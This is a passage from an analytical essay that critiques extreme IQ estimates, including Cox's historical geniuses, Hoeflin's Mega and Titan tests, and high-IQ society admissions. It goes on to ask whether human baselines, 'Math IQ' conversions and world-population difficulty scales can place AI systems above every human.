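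Simonton then used Cox's eight sets of scores and the other two measures to fill in the missing values statistically, which gave an IQ for all 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. This means 34 of the IQs come from a formula and not from anyone reading about the man's childhood. The estimate for Bush drew angry replies both from people who thought it far too high and from people who thought it far too low. Simonton made little use of these IQs in his own conclusion. He found that a rating he calls Intellectual Brilliance, which covers curiosity, wide interests and inventiveness as well as intelligence, predicted how historians judge a presidency, and that IQ added nothing to the prediction once this rating was included.

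### What a recorded feat can establish

Cox chose people for their achievements, and her raters scored them partly on what they had achieved. Many had begun the work that made them famous by the age of 26. This made high average IQ estimates almost inevitable, so they aren't evidence that eminence requires a high IQ. The childhood records have a similar weakness. In Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, the psychologist Howard Gardner admires the labour that went into the study but says biographers tend to look for signs of precocity in people who later became famous, or even invent them. A fair comparison would need equally full records of schoolmates who stayed obscure, but people rarely write such records.

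Occasionally a real test score exists to compare with the later record. Luis Alvarez and William Shockley both took Terman's test as boys in California, and both scored too low to enter his study of gifted children. Alvarez had a doctorate in physics at 25, Shockley helped invent the transistor, and each won a Nobel Prize. None of the 1,528 children Terman accepted won one. A rater using Cox's method would surely have given both men high IQs. Their cases show that an IQ estimated from achievements can be much higher than the person's actual test score. Two cases picked for their irony can't show how often such estimates are wrong, and a single test at age ten is also subject to error.

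Simonton thinks that the two kinds of IQ measure different things. The Stanford-Binet covers skills that nearly everyone acquires by adulthood, such as reading and simple arithmetic, so a child scores high by acquiring them early. Cox's subjects often earned their points with skills that few adults ever have. Mozart was composing as a small child, but the average person never learns to compose. Raters therefore had no mental age to divide by Mozart's real one, and had to make up a number. An AI system that solves an open mathematical problem presents the same difficulty, since no age group can do that either.

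The scale has even less meaning for the later period. If Goethe had an IQ of 200 at 26, his mental age was 52. Since average scores level off in the mid-teens, a man of 26 who did as well as a typical person of 52 would not have been remarkable. The blog post on Goethe takes the figure to mean only that he had accomplished a great deal for his age. Terman wrote in his introduction to the book that the task was to find the IQ "that would most reasonably account for the recorded facts", rather than the one the person probably had. Even Arthur Jensen, a psychologist whom Gould criticised for taking Cox's figures seriously, later conceded in *Giftedness and genius* that the literature on genius could claim little besides "biographical anecdotes and speculation".

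The anecdotes can still be good evidence of particular abilities. Galton's letter proves that he could write such a letter before he turned five. It is weaker evidence for the accomplishments he lists in it, because we have only his word for them, and someone, probably Galton himself, scratched out one of the numbers he claimed he could multiply by and pasted paper over another. Sound evidence sets only a lower bound on what the person could do in that skill at that age, because biographers seldom record what a child tried and failed to do. Children may also have lacked the opportunity to show what they could do, so we can infer little from Faraday's errands about what he could have done at twelve with a laboratory.

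## Did tests built for one person in a million measure what they claimed?

Cox could not test the people she studied, but living adults can attempt harder questions than standard IQ tests contain. From the late 1970s, a few American hobbyists wrote tests made up mostly of such questions. The best known is the Mega Test by Ronald Hoeflin, who wanted to identify people with one-in-a-million ability. These tests use a standard deviation of 16, so one in a million corresponds to an IQ of 176.

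### A month and a library

*Omni*, a popular science and science fiction magazine, printed the Mega Test in April 1985. The test has 24 verbal analogies, 12 spatial problems and 12 numerical ones. Readers worked unsupervised at home and posted their answers to Hoeflin. There was no time limit, though the instructions suggested spending no more than a month, and readers could use reference books and a pocket calculator. Some of the analogies are easy under those conditions. For example, a thesaurus will supply *riparian*, the word that goes with *river* as *littoral* goes with *sea*. Most questions were much harder. *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) counts 3,258 readers who sent in answers. They averaged 15 right, and the highest score was 45.

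*Omni* had printed a similar test by Kevin Langdon in 1979. Langdon estimated that about 27,000 people took it, and its highest possible score is an IQ of 176. In 1990 the magazine printed Hoeflin's Titan Test, which he meant to be harder than the Mega Test. Five of its 48 questions are versions of one problem. An ant sits at each corner of a solid, and all the ants set off at once, each along an edge it picks at random. The test-taker has to find the chance that no two ants meet, either on the way or at the next corner. On a tetrahedron the ants have 81 combinations of moves and avoid each other in 6 of them, so the answer is 2 in 27. The last version uses an icosahedron, which has 244 million combinations, and a computer can check them all. The rules forbade computers, but Wooten reminded Hoeflin in *A Letter from Glen Wooten* that there had never been a way to stop people from using one.

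### Turning answers into IQs

Hoeflin had no random sample of the public to compare his readers with, so he used the scores on other tests that many of them had reported to him. He described his fourth norming by this method in a May 1987 newsletter that the Mega Society has put online. Among readers who had taken the California Test of Mental Maturity, nine reported an IQ of 132 or less. Nine in the same group had 7 or fewer right answers on the Mega Test, so Hoeflin matched 7 right with an IQ of 132. Using another test, he matched 13 right with that IQ, and the average across five tests was 7.4 right.

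The nine people with the lowest IQs didn't have to be the nine with the lowest Mega scores. The method assumes only that the group covers about the same range of ability on both tests. Hoeflin would have gotten an equally orderly table by matching IQs with an unrelated measurement, such as shoe size, so the table isn't evidence that the Mega Test measures intelligence.

Between IQs of 132 and 156, the matched points lay almost on a straight line. Above 156 they dipped below it, and Hoeflin advised readers to follow the line instead of the points. He attributed the dip to regression to the mean, with too few people from the middle of the group moving up to replace the high scorers who fell back. His explanation is plausible, and following the line is stricter, since an IQ of 164 then requires 36 right answers instead of 34. But only about one person in 32,000 has an IQ of 164 or higher, so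 Hoeflin was setting aside his data well before he reached one in a million.

Hoeflin estimated the one-in-a-million level by counting people. About 90 test-takers had passed his mark for one in 30,000, and 9 had passed his mark for one in 300,000. Three should therefore be at one in a million, so he put that level at 45 correct answers. He wrote that he had to bend the curve a bit to make this fit. The count works only if people at all these levels were equally likely to take the test. Yet in the same article he rejects his own second norming for making that assumption, because the test was voluntary and more intelligent people were probably more likely to try it.

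Later norms used SAT scores. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming*, Hoeflin (1998) explains that he calculated the IQs for 4 to 39 right answers by comparison with 222 SAT scores. He extrapolated the IQs above that, and adds that opinions vary on how to do it. In these norms, 39 right is an IQ of 168, or about one person in 94,000. The one-in-a-million level is more than ten times rarer and lies somewhere among the nine scores above 39, for which he had no usable comparison.

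A sample of 3,000 ordinary people would almost certainly contain nobody at the one-in-3-million level, so it can't show whether a test's scale still holds there. Some test designers think this problem has a solution. Melão Junior claims that a sample of that size is enough to fix a test's ceiling at that level, by using the lower scores to build a scale that extends to the higher ones.

### Where is one in a million?

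People who worked closely with the test disagreed about how many right answers marked the one-in-a-million level. Two Mega Society members, Keith Raniere and Dean Inada, worked from the individual questions. Inada's *Reply to Chris Cole on Norming High-Range Tests* describes one such approach. The tester estimates how likely people at each percentile are to get each question right, then finds the percentile that best explains one person's right and wrong answers. Working from the questions put the level as low as 39 or 41, according to remarks by Hoeflin that Langdon quotes in *Reply to Ron Hoeflin on Intelligence Scales and High-IQ-Society Admission Cutoffs*. Hoeflin's own figure was 43, and Langdon's, from a straight line through the whole test, was 46.

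The differences look small on a 48-question test. Redvaldsen's count of *Omni* readers makes it possible to see how many people each figure lets in:

| One-in-a-million level | Proposed by | *Omni* readers who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 39 right | Raniere and Inada, lower figure | 29 |
| 41 right | Raniere and Inada, higher figure | 18 |
| 43 right | Hoeflin | 7 |
| 46 right | Langdon | 0 |

The United States had about 238 million people in 1985, so about 238 of them, including children, were at the one-in-a-million level. If 39 right answers marked that level, about one in eight of those people must have read *Omni*, worked through the test and posted their answers, which is hard to believe even if a few readers lived abroad. Seven people would be about 3 percent, which isn't obviously impossible, and neither is zero.

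Hoeflin defended setting the level at 43 because it is midway between 46 and the average of 39 and 41. Langdon replied that this would make sense only if they were using numerology.

Chance alone can move a score by as much as these experts disagreed. Someone with a 90 percent chance of getting each question right will average about 43, but luck will typically move the score about two questions either way. In an article on the Mega Society's site, Langdon argues that there is very little data near the top of the test and that careless errors and small flaws in the questions obscure real differences between people. In the same article, he puts the level at 47 right, then subtracts a point to allow for the difficulty of scoring so close to the ceiling, which brings him back to 46.

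### The best of 1,566 volunteers

Redvaldsen's study is the most thorough attempt by an outsider to check the official norms. He began by estimating the IQ of an average *Omni* test-taker. Readers had reported 121 usable scores on three other tests, and from these he estimated that 15 right answers correspond to an IQ of 137. He left out Stanford-Binet scores because many were above the highest IQ the test gives adults and so probably dated from childhood.

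He then spread the 1,566 readers with 15 or more right answers over the part of the normal curve above an IQ of 137. About 41 percent of people on that part of the curve fall between 137 and 139, so he gave those IQs to the lowest 41 percent or so of the readers, who had 15 to 19 right. He worked upwards in steps of three IQ points to the single reader with 45 right, who got an IQ of 170. He concluded that the test reaches the one-in-a-million level at 46, 47 or 48 right.

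This method treats the 1,566 volunteers as a random sample of everyone with an IQ of 137 or more. About one person in 96 has such an IQ, so a random sample of the public would need about 151,000 people to include 1,566 of them. The best of 151,000 people is, on average, one in 151,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170 on the normal curve. The top reader's score therefore follows from the number of volunteers and the starting point of 137, and would be the same whatever the questions measured.

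The one-in-a-million result comes about in the same way. A random sample of 151,000 people contains, on average, 0.15 people at that level, so the method will nearly always place the level above the best score anyone achieved. On the Mega Test, the only scores left were 46, 47 and 48. Redvaldsen also finds that if the average reader had an IQ of 131 instead of 137, 45 right answers would still give an IQ of at least 167. This check offers little reassurance because it repeats the same arithmetic with a different starting point.

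The estimate depends heavily on who volunteered. If people at the one-in-a-million level were about 46 times as likely to take part as other people above 137, seven of them would have done so, and Hoeflin's figure of 43 would be right. They may instead have been less likely to take part, if they had demanding jobs and other uses for a month of their time. Redvaldsen acknowledges that the volunteers selected themselves, "possibly with excess time on their hands", and that the top scorers may not be typical of people at their level. But his norms don't adjust for this, and nobody has the data to do so.

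Redvaldsen was surprised that the Titan Test seems to have a lower ceiling than the Mega Test, but sample size probably explains part of this result too. He had Titan scores for only 391 readers, 167 of whom were above his starting point. The best of so few people would rank at about one in 19,000. He also has some separate evidence from 83 people who took both tests. The one who scored a perfect 48 on the Titan Test scored 44 on the Mega Test, and the next two also scored slightly lower on the Mega Test. But the group as a whole scored higher on the Mega Test, so this is thin support for a difference at the very top.

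Redvaldsen's norms are at least lower than the official ones. The same 43 correct answers gave an IQ of 172 under Hoeflin's 1987 norms, 177 under his 1989 norms and 165 under Redvaldsen's. On the normal curve, those scores correspond to about one person in 300,000, one in 1.3 million and one in 41,000.

### Do high scorers also do well on other tests?

If the Mega Test measures intelligence, people who do well on it should also do well on established IQ tests. Redvaldsen cites correlations of 0.374 with the Stanford-Binet and only 0.137 with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the most widely used IQ test for adults. The Mega Test's correlations with two other tests were higher, at about 0.56 each. Standard IQ tests usually correlate with one another at around 0.8 in the general population.

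These figures rest on few people. The pairs of scores that Redvaldsen prints, 38 for the Stanford-Binet and 25 for the WAIS, give correlations of about 0.12 and 0.21, so it is uncertain even which of the two correlates more strongly with the Mega Test. The reader who reported the highest WAIS score, 164, got 15 right on the Mega Test, which is exactly average. The reader with the highest Mega score in the WAIS group, 33, reported a WAIS score of 133. Readers reported their Stanford-Binet and WAIS scores themselves, sometimes years after the test, so some may be wrong.

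The designers' reply is that a narrow range of ability lowers any correlation, as it may have done among Cox's geniuses, and nearly everyone who took the Mega Test was well above average. Langdon, in *Reply to Grady Towers*, applies a standard correction:

corrected correlation = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

Here r is the observed correlation and k is the standard deviation of IQs in the population (16) divided by that among test-takers (9.5), or about 1.68. Langdon uses the formula to raise a correlation of 0.6 to 0.784. The same formula raises 0.374 to 0.56 and 0.137 to 0.23, so the narrow range of IQs among test-takers explains part of the weakness, but both correlations are still low after the correction.

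The corrected figure is also less relevant here because it estimates how well two tests would agree if everybody took them. Hoeflin built the Mega Test to separate people within the top one percent, and the uncorrected correlation of 0.374 is closer to what we need for judging that. At that correlation, someone who scores 3.6 standard deviations above the average reader on the Mega Test, as the best reader did, should be only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average reader on the Stanford-Binet. A test can agree well with others over the whole population and still be a poor guide to which of two very able people is abler.

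Grady Towers, a member of several high-IQ societies who analysed the data himself, argues in *Five Letters from Grady Towers* (1998) that general intelligence explains less and less of people's results in abler groups, until in the top one percent it is no more important than particular talents. He illustrates this with an imaginary test, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. But he also had scores for 46 people who had taken both the Mega Test and Langdon's test, which consists almost entirely of abstract puzzles. Their scores on the verbal half of the Mega Test had a correlation of only 0.16 with their scores on Langdon's test, while the correlation for the other half was much higher. Towers concluded that Hoeflin had tried to combine two different abilities in one score.

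Langdon's puzzle test and the Mega Test seem to measure something in common. In *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, Langdon reports a correlation of 0.61 between his test and the whole Mega Test in one sample, but only 0.35 in another. The shared factor could be high intelligence, or it could be skill at puzzles and the patience to finish them.

### The case for hard questions and unlimited time

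Roger Carlson reviewed the Mega Test in 1991 for *Test Critiques*, a reference work for professionals. He found Hoeflin's approach inventive and internally consistent, but objected that it broke good practice by "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample". He was also concerned that nobody supervised the test and that scores depended partly on access to libraries. The Mega Society quotes his verdict on its *About* page.

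Langdon called the review "somewhat short-sighted", and the designers have a case. According to the introduction in *Omni*, the difference between an IQ of 145 and one of 150 on a standard test may depend on one or two answers, so a single slip can lower a score by several points. A test with dozens of hard questions can better distinguish between able people. Redvaldsen notes that Hoeflin also removed one way of cheating by allowing reference books.

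In Noesis (1995), an issue of the Mega Society's journal, Langdon quotes figures on time limits from the psychologist Arthur Jensen. Fifteen extra minutes on a 30-minute IQ test raised scores by an average of 1.5 percent. An extra 30 minutes on a 20-minute test raised them by 1.7 percent, and an extra 20 minutes on another 30-minute test raised them by 6.3 percent. Jensen also describes a task that measures almost nothing but speed, in which children have three minutes to write X's in 300 boxes. Its correlation with general intelligence was only about 0.2. If speed contributes so little, a test should lose little by having no time limit.

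This supports dropping a short time limit. It is weaker support for a test that takes a month, because none of Jensen's subjects had weeks to work or the use of a library. Over a month, people will differ a lot in how much work they are willing to do. Christopher Langan scored 42 on the Mega Test and later 47 on a second attempt under the name Eric Hart. He told Darryl Miyaguchi, who ran the website *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, that on the first attempt he had aimed to reach the Mega Society's level, which *Omni* had given as 42, with as little effort as possible. The chemist Cedric Stratton wrote to Hoeflin that he too had done "just enough", but then learned that the society had since raised its standard. An AI evaluator would call this a failure of elicitation. We can't tell how much of Langan's gain came from trying harder, since a second attempt also brings practice and more time.

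Another problem with hard questions is that a clever test-taker may find more than one defensible answer. Hoeflin tried out this question on volunteers in the 1980s. A box holds ten marbles of unknown colours. You draw one at random and put it back, and after doing this ten times you have seen only white marbles. What is the chance that all ten marbles in the box are white?

Inada wrote to Hoeflin that he could imagine arguments for several answers. The chance that all ten marbles are white depends on what one assumes about the box beforehand. If each marble had an even chance of being white, the answer is about 7 percent. If every number of white marbles from zero to ten was equally likely, it is about 67 percent. The question doesn't specify which assumption applies. Hoeflin later built the Titan Test from the best of his trial questions, and presumably dropped some of the faulty ones.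 But when three questions separate one proposed cutoff from another, even one or two ambiguous questions can decide who qualifies.

### Who certifies the score?

Hoeflin wrote the Mega Test, normed it and marked answers for a fee. He also founded four of the societies that used his tests for admission, according to the Mega Society's *The Ultra Test*. The Mega Society's constitution requires a score at the one-in-a-million level on a test "credibly claimed by its authors" to work at that level. The members, who have already qualified, vote on which tests and qualifying scores to accept.

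Members of the Mega Society have voted on its admission level several times. They set it at 43 right answers on the Mega Test and raised the qualifying IQ on Langdon's test from 173 to 175. An older set of rules let them choose a level anywhere from 4.25 to 4.76 standard deviations above the mean, so a society for one person in a million could have admitted one in 94,000. In another article on the society's site, Langdon suggested claiming only one in 300,000, because he doubted that either test was accurate near its ceiling. When Hoeflin later proposed a level of 15 in a million, Langdon opposed it, partly because he thought people join such societies for their selectivity. He may be right about the members, but their reasons for joining have no bearing on what the tests can measure.

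Some people with professional training have supported the societies' claims. The Mega Society cites a 1999 report by a committee of the Prometheus Society, which admits about one person in 30,000. The ten-member committee, which included four psychologists, found that the Mega, Titan and Langdon tests could all identify people at the one-in-a-million level. But the committee was judging tests for its own society's admissions and, like Hoeflin, couldn't draw on a random sample of people at that level.

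The society has since dropped all three tests because their answers leaked. It now accepts two other tests by Hoeflin and requires 70 points out of 72 on one of them, the Ultra Test. *Ultra Test Results* (Hoeflin, 1997) lists the scores of that test's early norming group, the 33 people who had taken it by July 1996. The highest was 68, two points below the society's requirement.

Such claims have no obvious limit. Scientific American's *When High IQs Hang Out* mentions the Grail Society, which says it is open to one person in 100 billion and has no members. High scorers also have little reason to let anyone check their results. Rosner points out in *Rick Rosner's Somewhat Incoherent Comments on Langdon's Tests* that vos Savant could answer every question on a new test correctly and still get a lower IQ than the one she was famous for.

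Guinness, which had listed her childhood score as a record, dropped its highest-IQ category in 1990 because it considered the tests too unreliable to identify a single record holder. But the World Mind Sports Council, which organises memory competitions, has recognised YoungHoon Kim as the person with the world's highest IQ, at 276, according to *South Korean recognized as person with world’s highest IQ* (Song, 2024). The article names Terence Tao as the previous holder, though Tao's 230 comes from childhood tests and isn't on the same scale.

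The council's president has never seen evidence for the score, according to VICE's *The ‘World’s Smartest Man’ Absolutely Hates Me*. Neither has the president of the World Memory Championships, who nevertheless made Kim a vice-president of that organisation. An expert VICE doesn't name thinks the figure started as a 210 on a test called the VNPT-II. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, 210 is 110/15, or 7.33, standard deviations above the mean. On a scale with a standard deviation of 24, the same result becomes 100 + 7.33 × 24 = 276. The conversion makes the number larger without making the result rarer. The test was normed on 32 people, far too few to support even a score of 210.

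VICE obtained a document listing some of Kim's scores on other tests. Antjuan Finch, who is active in high-IQ testing, used it to estimate Kim's IQ at between 160 and 172. Kim maintains that the record is official. He told VICE that he would show his evidence to a certification body such as Guinness but had no reason to give it to a journalist.

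## Can an AI system be placed on a human scale above every human?

When developers call an AI system superhuman, they have usually compared its score with a human baseline, the measured performance of a group of people on the same tasks. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 of these baselines and concluded that their methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure how people and models differ. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a paper Wei also worked on, criticize baselines that used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, or didn't report the uncertainty in their results. Wei and colleagues recommend how to design, run and report a baseline, and condense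 their recommendations into a checklist.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, counts 146 papers that report one and 305 that don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these, 49 report a human baseline, but only one gives the time limit and only one gives the screen resolution. People who get ten seconds per picture on a phone will score lower than people who get an hour and a large monitor, and readers of most of these papers can't tell what conditions people were tested under.

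*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers should report how many people took part in a human comparison, their qualifications and the resources they could use. Where a human comparison isn't feasible, developers should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. That rule would apply to any task that nobody can do.

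Better reporting would still not be enough to place a system above every human. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 people chosen at random from around the world, and the system beats them all. At 95 percent confidence, this shows that fewer than about 3 people in 1,000 could beat the system, which could still be as many as 25 million people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind plan for testing AI systems, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample. They point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, since the best of 1,000 people depends heavily on who happens to be among them.

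Testing experts instead of the public raises the standard but still doesn't show whether a model outperforms every human. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts average about 70 percent, and Romero and colleagues cite models that score 85 to 88 percent. These models beat the average expert, but the average doesn't show how the best expert would do.

### From a perfect score to an IQ of 177

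One way around the sampling problem is to count only the few people at the top who match the system. Canary Institute's 2026 blog post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* does this for mathematics. It divides the number of Americans who reach a given level in school competitions each year by the roughly 4.1 million children born in the United States in a year, then finds the IQ that is equally rare on the normal curve.

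| Level reached | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math IQ" | First AI system to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, an invitational exam | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Olympiad team member | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect Olympiad score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Huawei's and RedNote's systems (2026) |

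According to the post, the systems with perfect scores have a Math IQ of at least 177, and at most 50 people in the country have comparable mathematical ability.

The arithmetic is correct. On the normal curve, a rarity of one in 8 million corresponds to 5.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 100 + 15 × 5.16 is 177. The method also has an advantage over Hoeflin's norms for the top of the Mega Test because it counts actual students, whereas he extrapolated from lower scores. But a count indicates a level of ability only if the students counted were selected by ability.

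### Six places on the team

The United States has six Olympiad team members a year because no country can send more than six. Iceland also sends six. According to Statistics Iceland's *Births 2009*, 4,835 children were born there in 2008 and 5,027 in 2009, so about one child in 820 from those years could expect a place. The same calculation gives Iceland's team members a Math IQ of about 145, 25 points below the American figure. For a country with 20 million births a year, it would give 175.

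This calculation does not use the problems or the contestants' scores on them. Iceland's team at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) scored 14, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 0 points out of 42, according to the IMO's published results. Most school students would score 0. All six members have a Math IQ of 145 because they were on the team, including the one who scored 0. The American team of 2026 scored 42, 42, 39, 37, 26 and 21, and each member gets 170.

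An AI system can't join a national team, so to put AlphaProof in this row, someone has to decide which score counts as a team member's. AlphaProof finished one point short of a gold medal. That score would have beaten two of the six Americans in 2026 and all six Icelanders in 2025, if we ignore differences between the years' problems. The gold medal cutoff is also partly a quota, since the organisers set it so that about one contestant in twelve gets gold.

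Counting places also overstates the number of people. MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) reports that one of the six Americans was competing for the fourth time and another for the second. If members attend twice on average, only three people from each birth year ever make the team, and the Math IQ rises from 170 to 172. Errors of this size hardly matter, because halving a count this far out on the curve adds only about two points. But this also means that twice as many people may be able to match one system as another that scores only two points higher.

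### Which people belong in the denominator?

A perfect score is a better basis for the calculation than a place on a team, because it at least describes what the student did. It still doesn't determine a single IQ. The post assumes that an American gets full marks about once every two years, but two did in 2026. We can compare those two with the children born in a typical year (4,130,665 in 2009, according to the National Center for Health Statistics (2011)), or with the roughly 300,000 students who enter the first round of the MAA's competitions each year, some of them outside the United States. We can also compare all seven perfect scorers in the world with the 666 contestants or with about 140 million births.

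| Perfect scores counted | Compared with | Rarity | "Math IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year (the post's estimate) | US births in a year | 1 in 8 million | 177 |
| 2 Americans in 2026 | US births in a year | 1 in 2.1 million | 173 |
| 2 Americans in 2026 | Entrants to the MAA's competitions | 1 in 150,000 | 165 |
| 7 contestants in 2026 | World births in a year | 1 in 20 million | 180 |
| 7 contestants in 2026 | All Olympiad contestants in 2026 | 1 in 95 | 135 |

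The performance is the same in every row, but the IQ ranges from 135 to 180. The low figure is clearly unfair because it compares the performance only with other contestants, who are already some of the best young mathematicians in their countries. The high figures are inflated because dividing by all the children born in a year treats everyone who didn't get a perfect score as someone who couldn't have. Most of those children never train for an Olympiad, and many never hear of it.

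The claim about 50 people has the same weakness. It seems to come from applying one in 8 million to the whole American population, which gives about 42. But people aged 20 or over can't enter, so nobody has counted how many former contestants and professional mathematicians could solve all six problems. There may be far more than 50, and some of them may have scored 30 at seventeen.

No system can score more than 42, so 177 is the highest Math IQ this method can give, even if the system could have solved much harder problems. The words "at least" in the post reflect this limit. A perfect score also can't convert to less than 170, because the quota lets only six Americans compete. That would hold even if the problems were so easy that the whole American team got full marks every year. An evaluator would describe these systems better by leaving out the IQ and saying that they wrote complete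 proofs for all six problems, which only seven of 666 selected students fully solved.

### A scale for all of humanity

Romero and colleagues propose a scale with one denominator for everything, the population of the whole world. That includes babies and people with dementia. The level of a question is

level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would answer it correctly)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, one in 100 is level 2, and one in 100,000 is level 5. Each step up makes success ten times rarer. (The paper also uses a variant that adds half a level to everything.)

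*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, introduces ADeLe, a system for describing test questions. ADeLe has a separate scale for each of 18 kinds of demand a question can make, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people believe and want. One of them, volume, depends on how long a competent person would need for the task. Each scale has a written rubric describing levels from 0 to "5 and above", and a language model rates each question on every rubric. A hard vocabulary question might get a 4 for comprehension and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

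These scales are criterion-referenced because their rubrics describe what a task requires. Zhou and colleagues assumed, as a rule of thumb, that each level on a rubric makes success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues set out to test this assumption against human results on questions that need no pictures.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, a school assessment | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
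| TIMSS, a school assessment | Pupils aged about 9 to 14, from 30 countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests | About 97,000 people, three-quarters of them in the US, plus three later samples | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British adults, recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test for language models | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate how the whole population would perform. For example, a PISA question gives a formula linking the length of a man's steps to how many he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. Only 19 percent of the 15-year-olds answered it correctly. Romero and colleagues give the model the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils, and ask it what percentage of all living people would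 succeed, taking into account factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. If the model answers 5 percent, the question moves from level 0.7 to level 1.3.

### How good are the estimates?

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues check the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They give a model the success rate of one subgroup of test-takers, such as women or younger people, and ask it to estimate the rate for all test-takers. The five models they tried were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

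The paper also reports how far the subgroups' own rates were from the overall rate. That gap is the error we would make by leaving the overall rate unadjusted, so it gives a simple baseline for judging the models' errors. On ICAR the baseline error was 6.8 points, and the best model cut it by more than half. On TIMSS it was 12.9 points, and two models did slightly better while three did worse. All five were worse than the baseline at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.66 against 0.79 for the unadjusted rates. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same cases. Still, using a language model seems to have added little on TIMSS, the most international of these checks.

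The errors also follow a pattern. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how accurate the models' estimates were. In a cluster that includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates barely tracked which questions pupils there found hard. Romero and colleagues argue that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance rather than failing at random. That may be right, but it is a problem for a world scale, because the five countries named in the first cluster hold only about one in twenty of the world's people.

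The step from a test's sample to the whole world is larger than any of these, and the models' estimates for it differ widely. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' results by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. Some difference is expected, since adults forget their school science and many people never learned it. But if all five models gave estimates for the same 57 questions, DeepSeek's must have differed from each other model's by at least 34 points on average. At least one of these sets of estimates is badly wrong about how much humanity knows, and no sample exists that could show which.

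### Thirty-two times rarer, or hardly rarer at all

Romero and colleagues then compare the rubric levels with these estimates. For each kind of demand, they take the questions where it is the most demanding part, average the estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and fit a straight line through the averages. If one step on the rubric makes success ten times rarer, the line has a slope of 1. In general,

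B = 10^slope

so a slope of 1.5 for volume gives a base of about 32, and a slope of 0.1 for spatial reasoning gives about 1.26. The table shows what some of these bases imply. The last column applies the formula for the level to a question that exactly one of the world's 8.3 billion people can answer.

| Kind of demand | Base | How much rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 | Level that one living person could reach |
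|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 million times | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000 times | 8.0 |
| *Original assumption for all scales* | *10* | *10,000 times* | *9.9* |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000 times | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 times | 14.1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9 times | 41 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7 times | 49 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 2.5 times | 99 |

Before this correction, a system at level 4 in both volume and comprehension would have looked equally impressive in each. The correction is therefore worth making. Romero and colleagues report that, with it, current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

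The individual bases are much less secure. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and some fit poorly. For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, which would mean that questions with higher ratings were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions at levels 3 and 4. Language models also produced both sets of numbers, with one rating the questions and others estimating how many people would answer them. A base close to 1 might mean that the rubric's upper levels are too easy, as the paper suggests, but it could equally mean that the ratings are poor or that these tests contain hardly any questions that require serious spatial reasoning.

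### Where the scale runs out of people

With a base of 10, the highest level a living person could reach is log₁₀(8.3 billion), or 9.92. If nobody can answer a question, the share that succeeds is zero and the formula gives no finite level. Including everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 100 billion people, would only raise the limit to about 11. We could also average people's chances of success instead of counting those who succeed. If the best person alive has a 10% chance of answering a question and nobody else has any, the level is 10.9. But no experiment could measure such a small share of humanity, and a language model's guess about it would be hard to trust.

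The data stop far below this limit. The five sources mostly contain questions written for schoolchildren and ordinary adults. A question that 1 percent of people can answer is at level 2, and one that a single person in the ReliabilityBench sample could answer would be at about 2.3. The seven or more levels between there and the best human performance already depend on extending a line beyond the data. Even level 5, the top of the existing rubrics, is well within the human range, since about 83,000 living people would succeed at that level with a base of 10.

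A level above 10 could therefore only come from the written rubric. Someone would have to describe what a level-11 task demands and claim that it is as far above level 10 as level 2 is above level 1. Romero and colleagues think that a human reference doesn't prevent us from measuring things beyond it. They write that we could take the average human foot as our unit and use it to measure other objects. The metre was similarly first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator.

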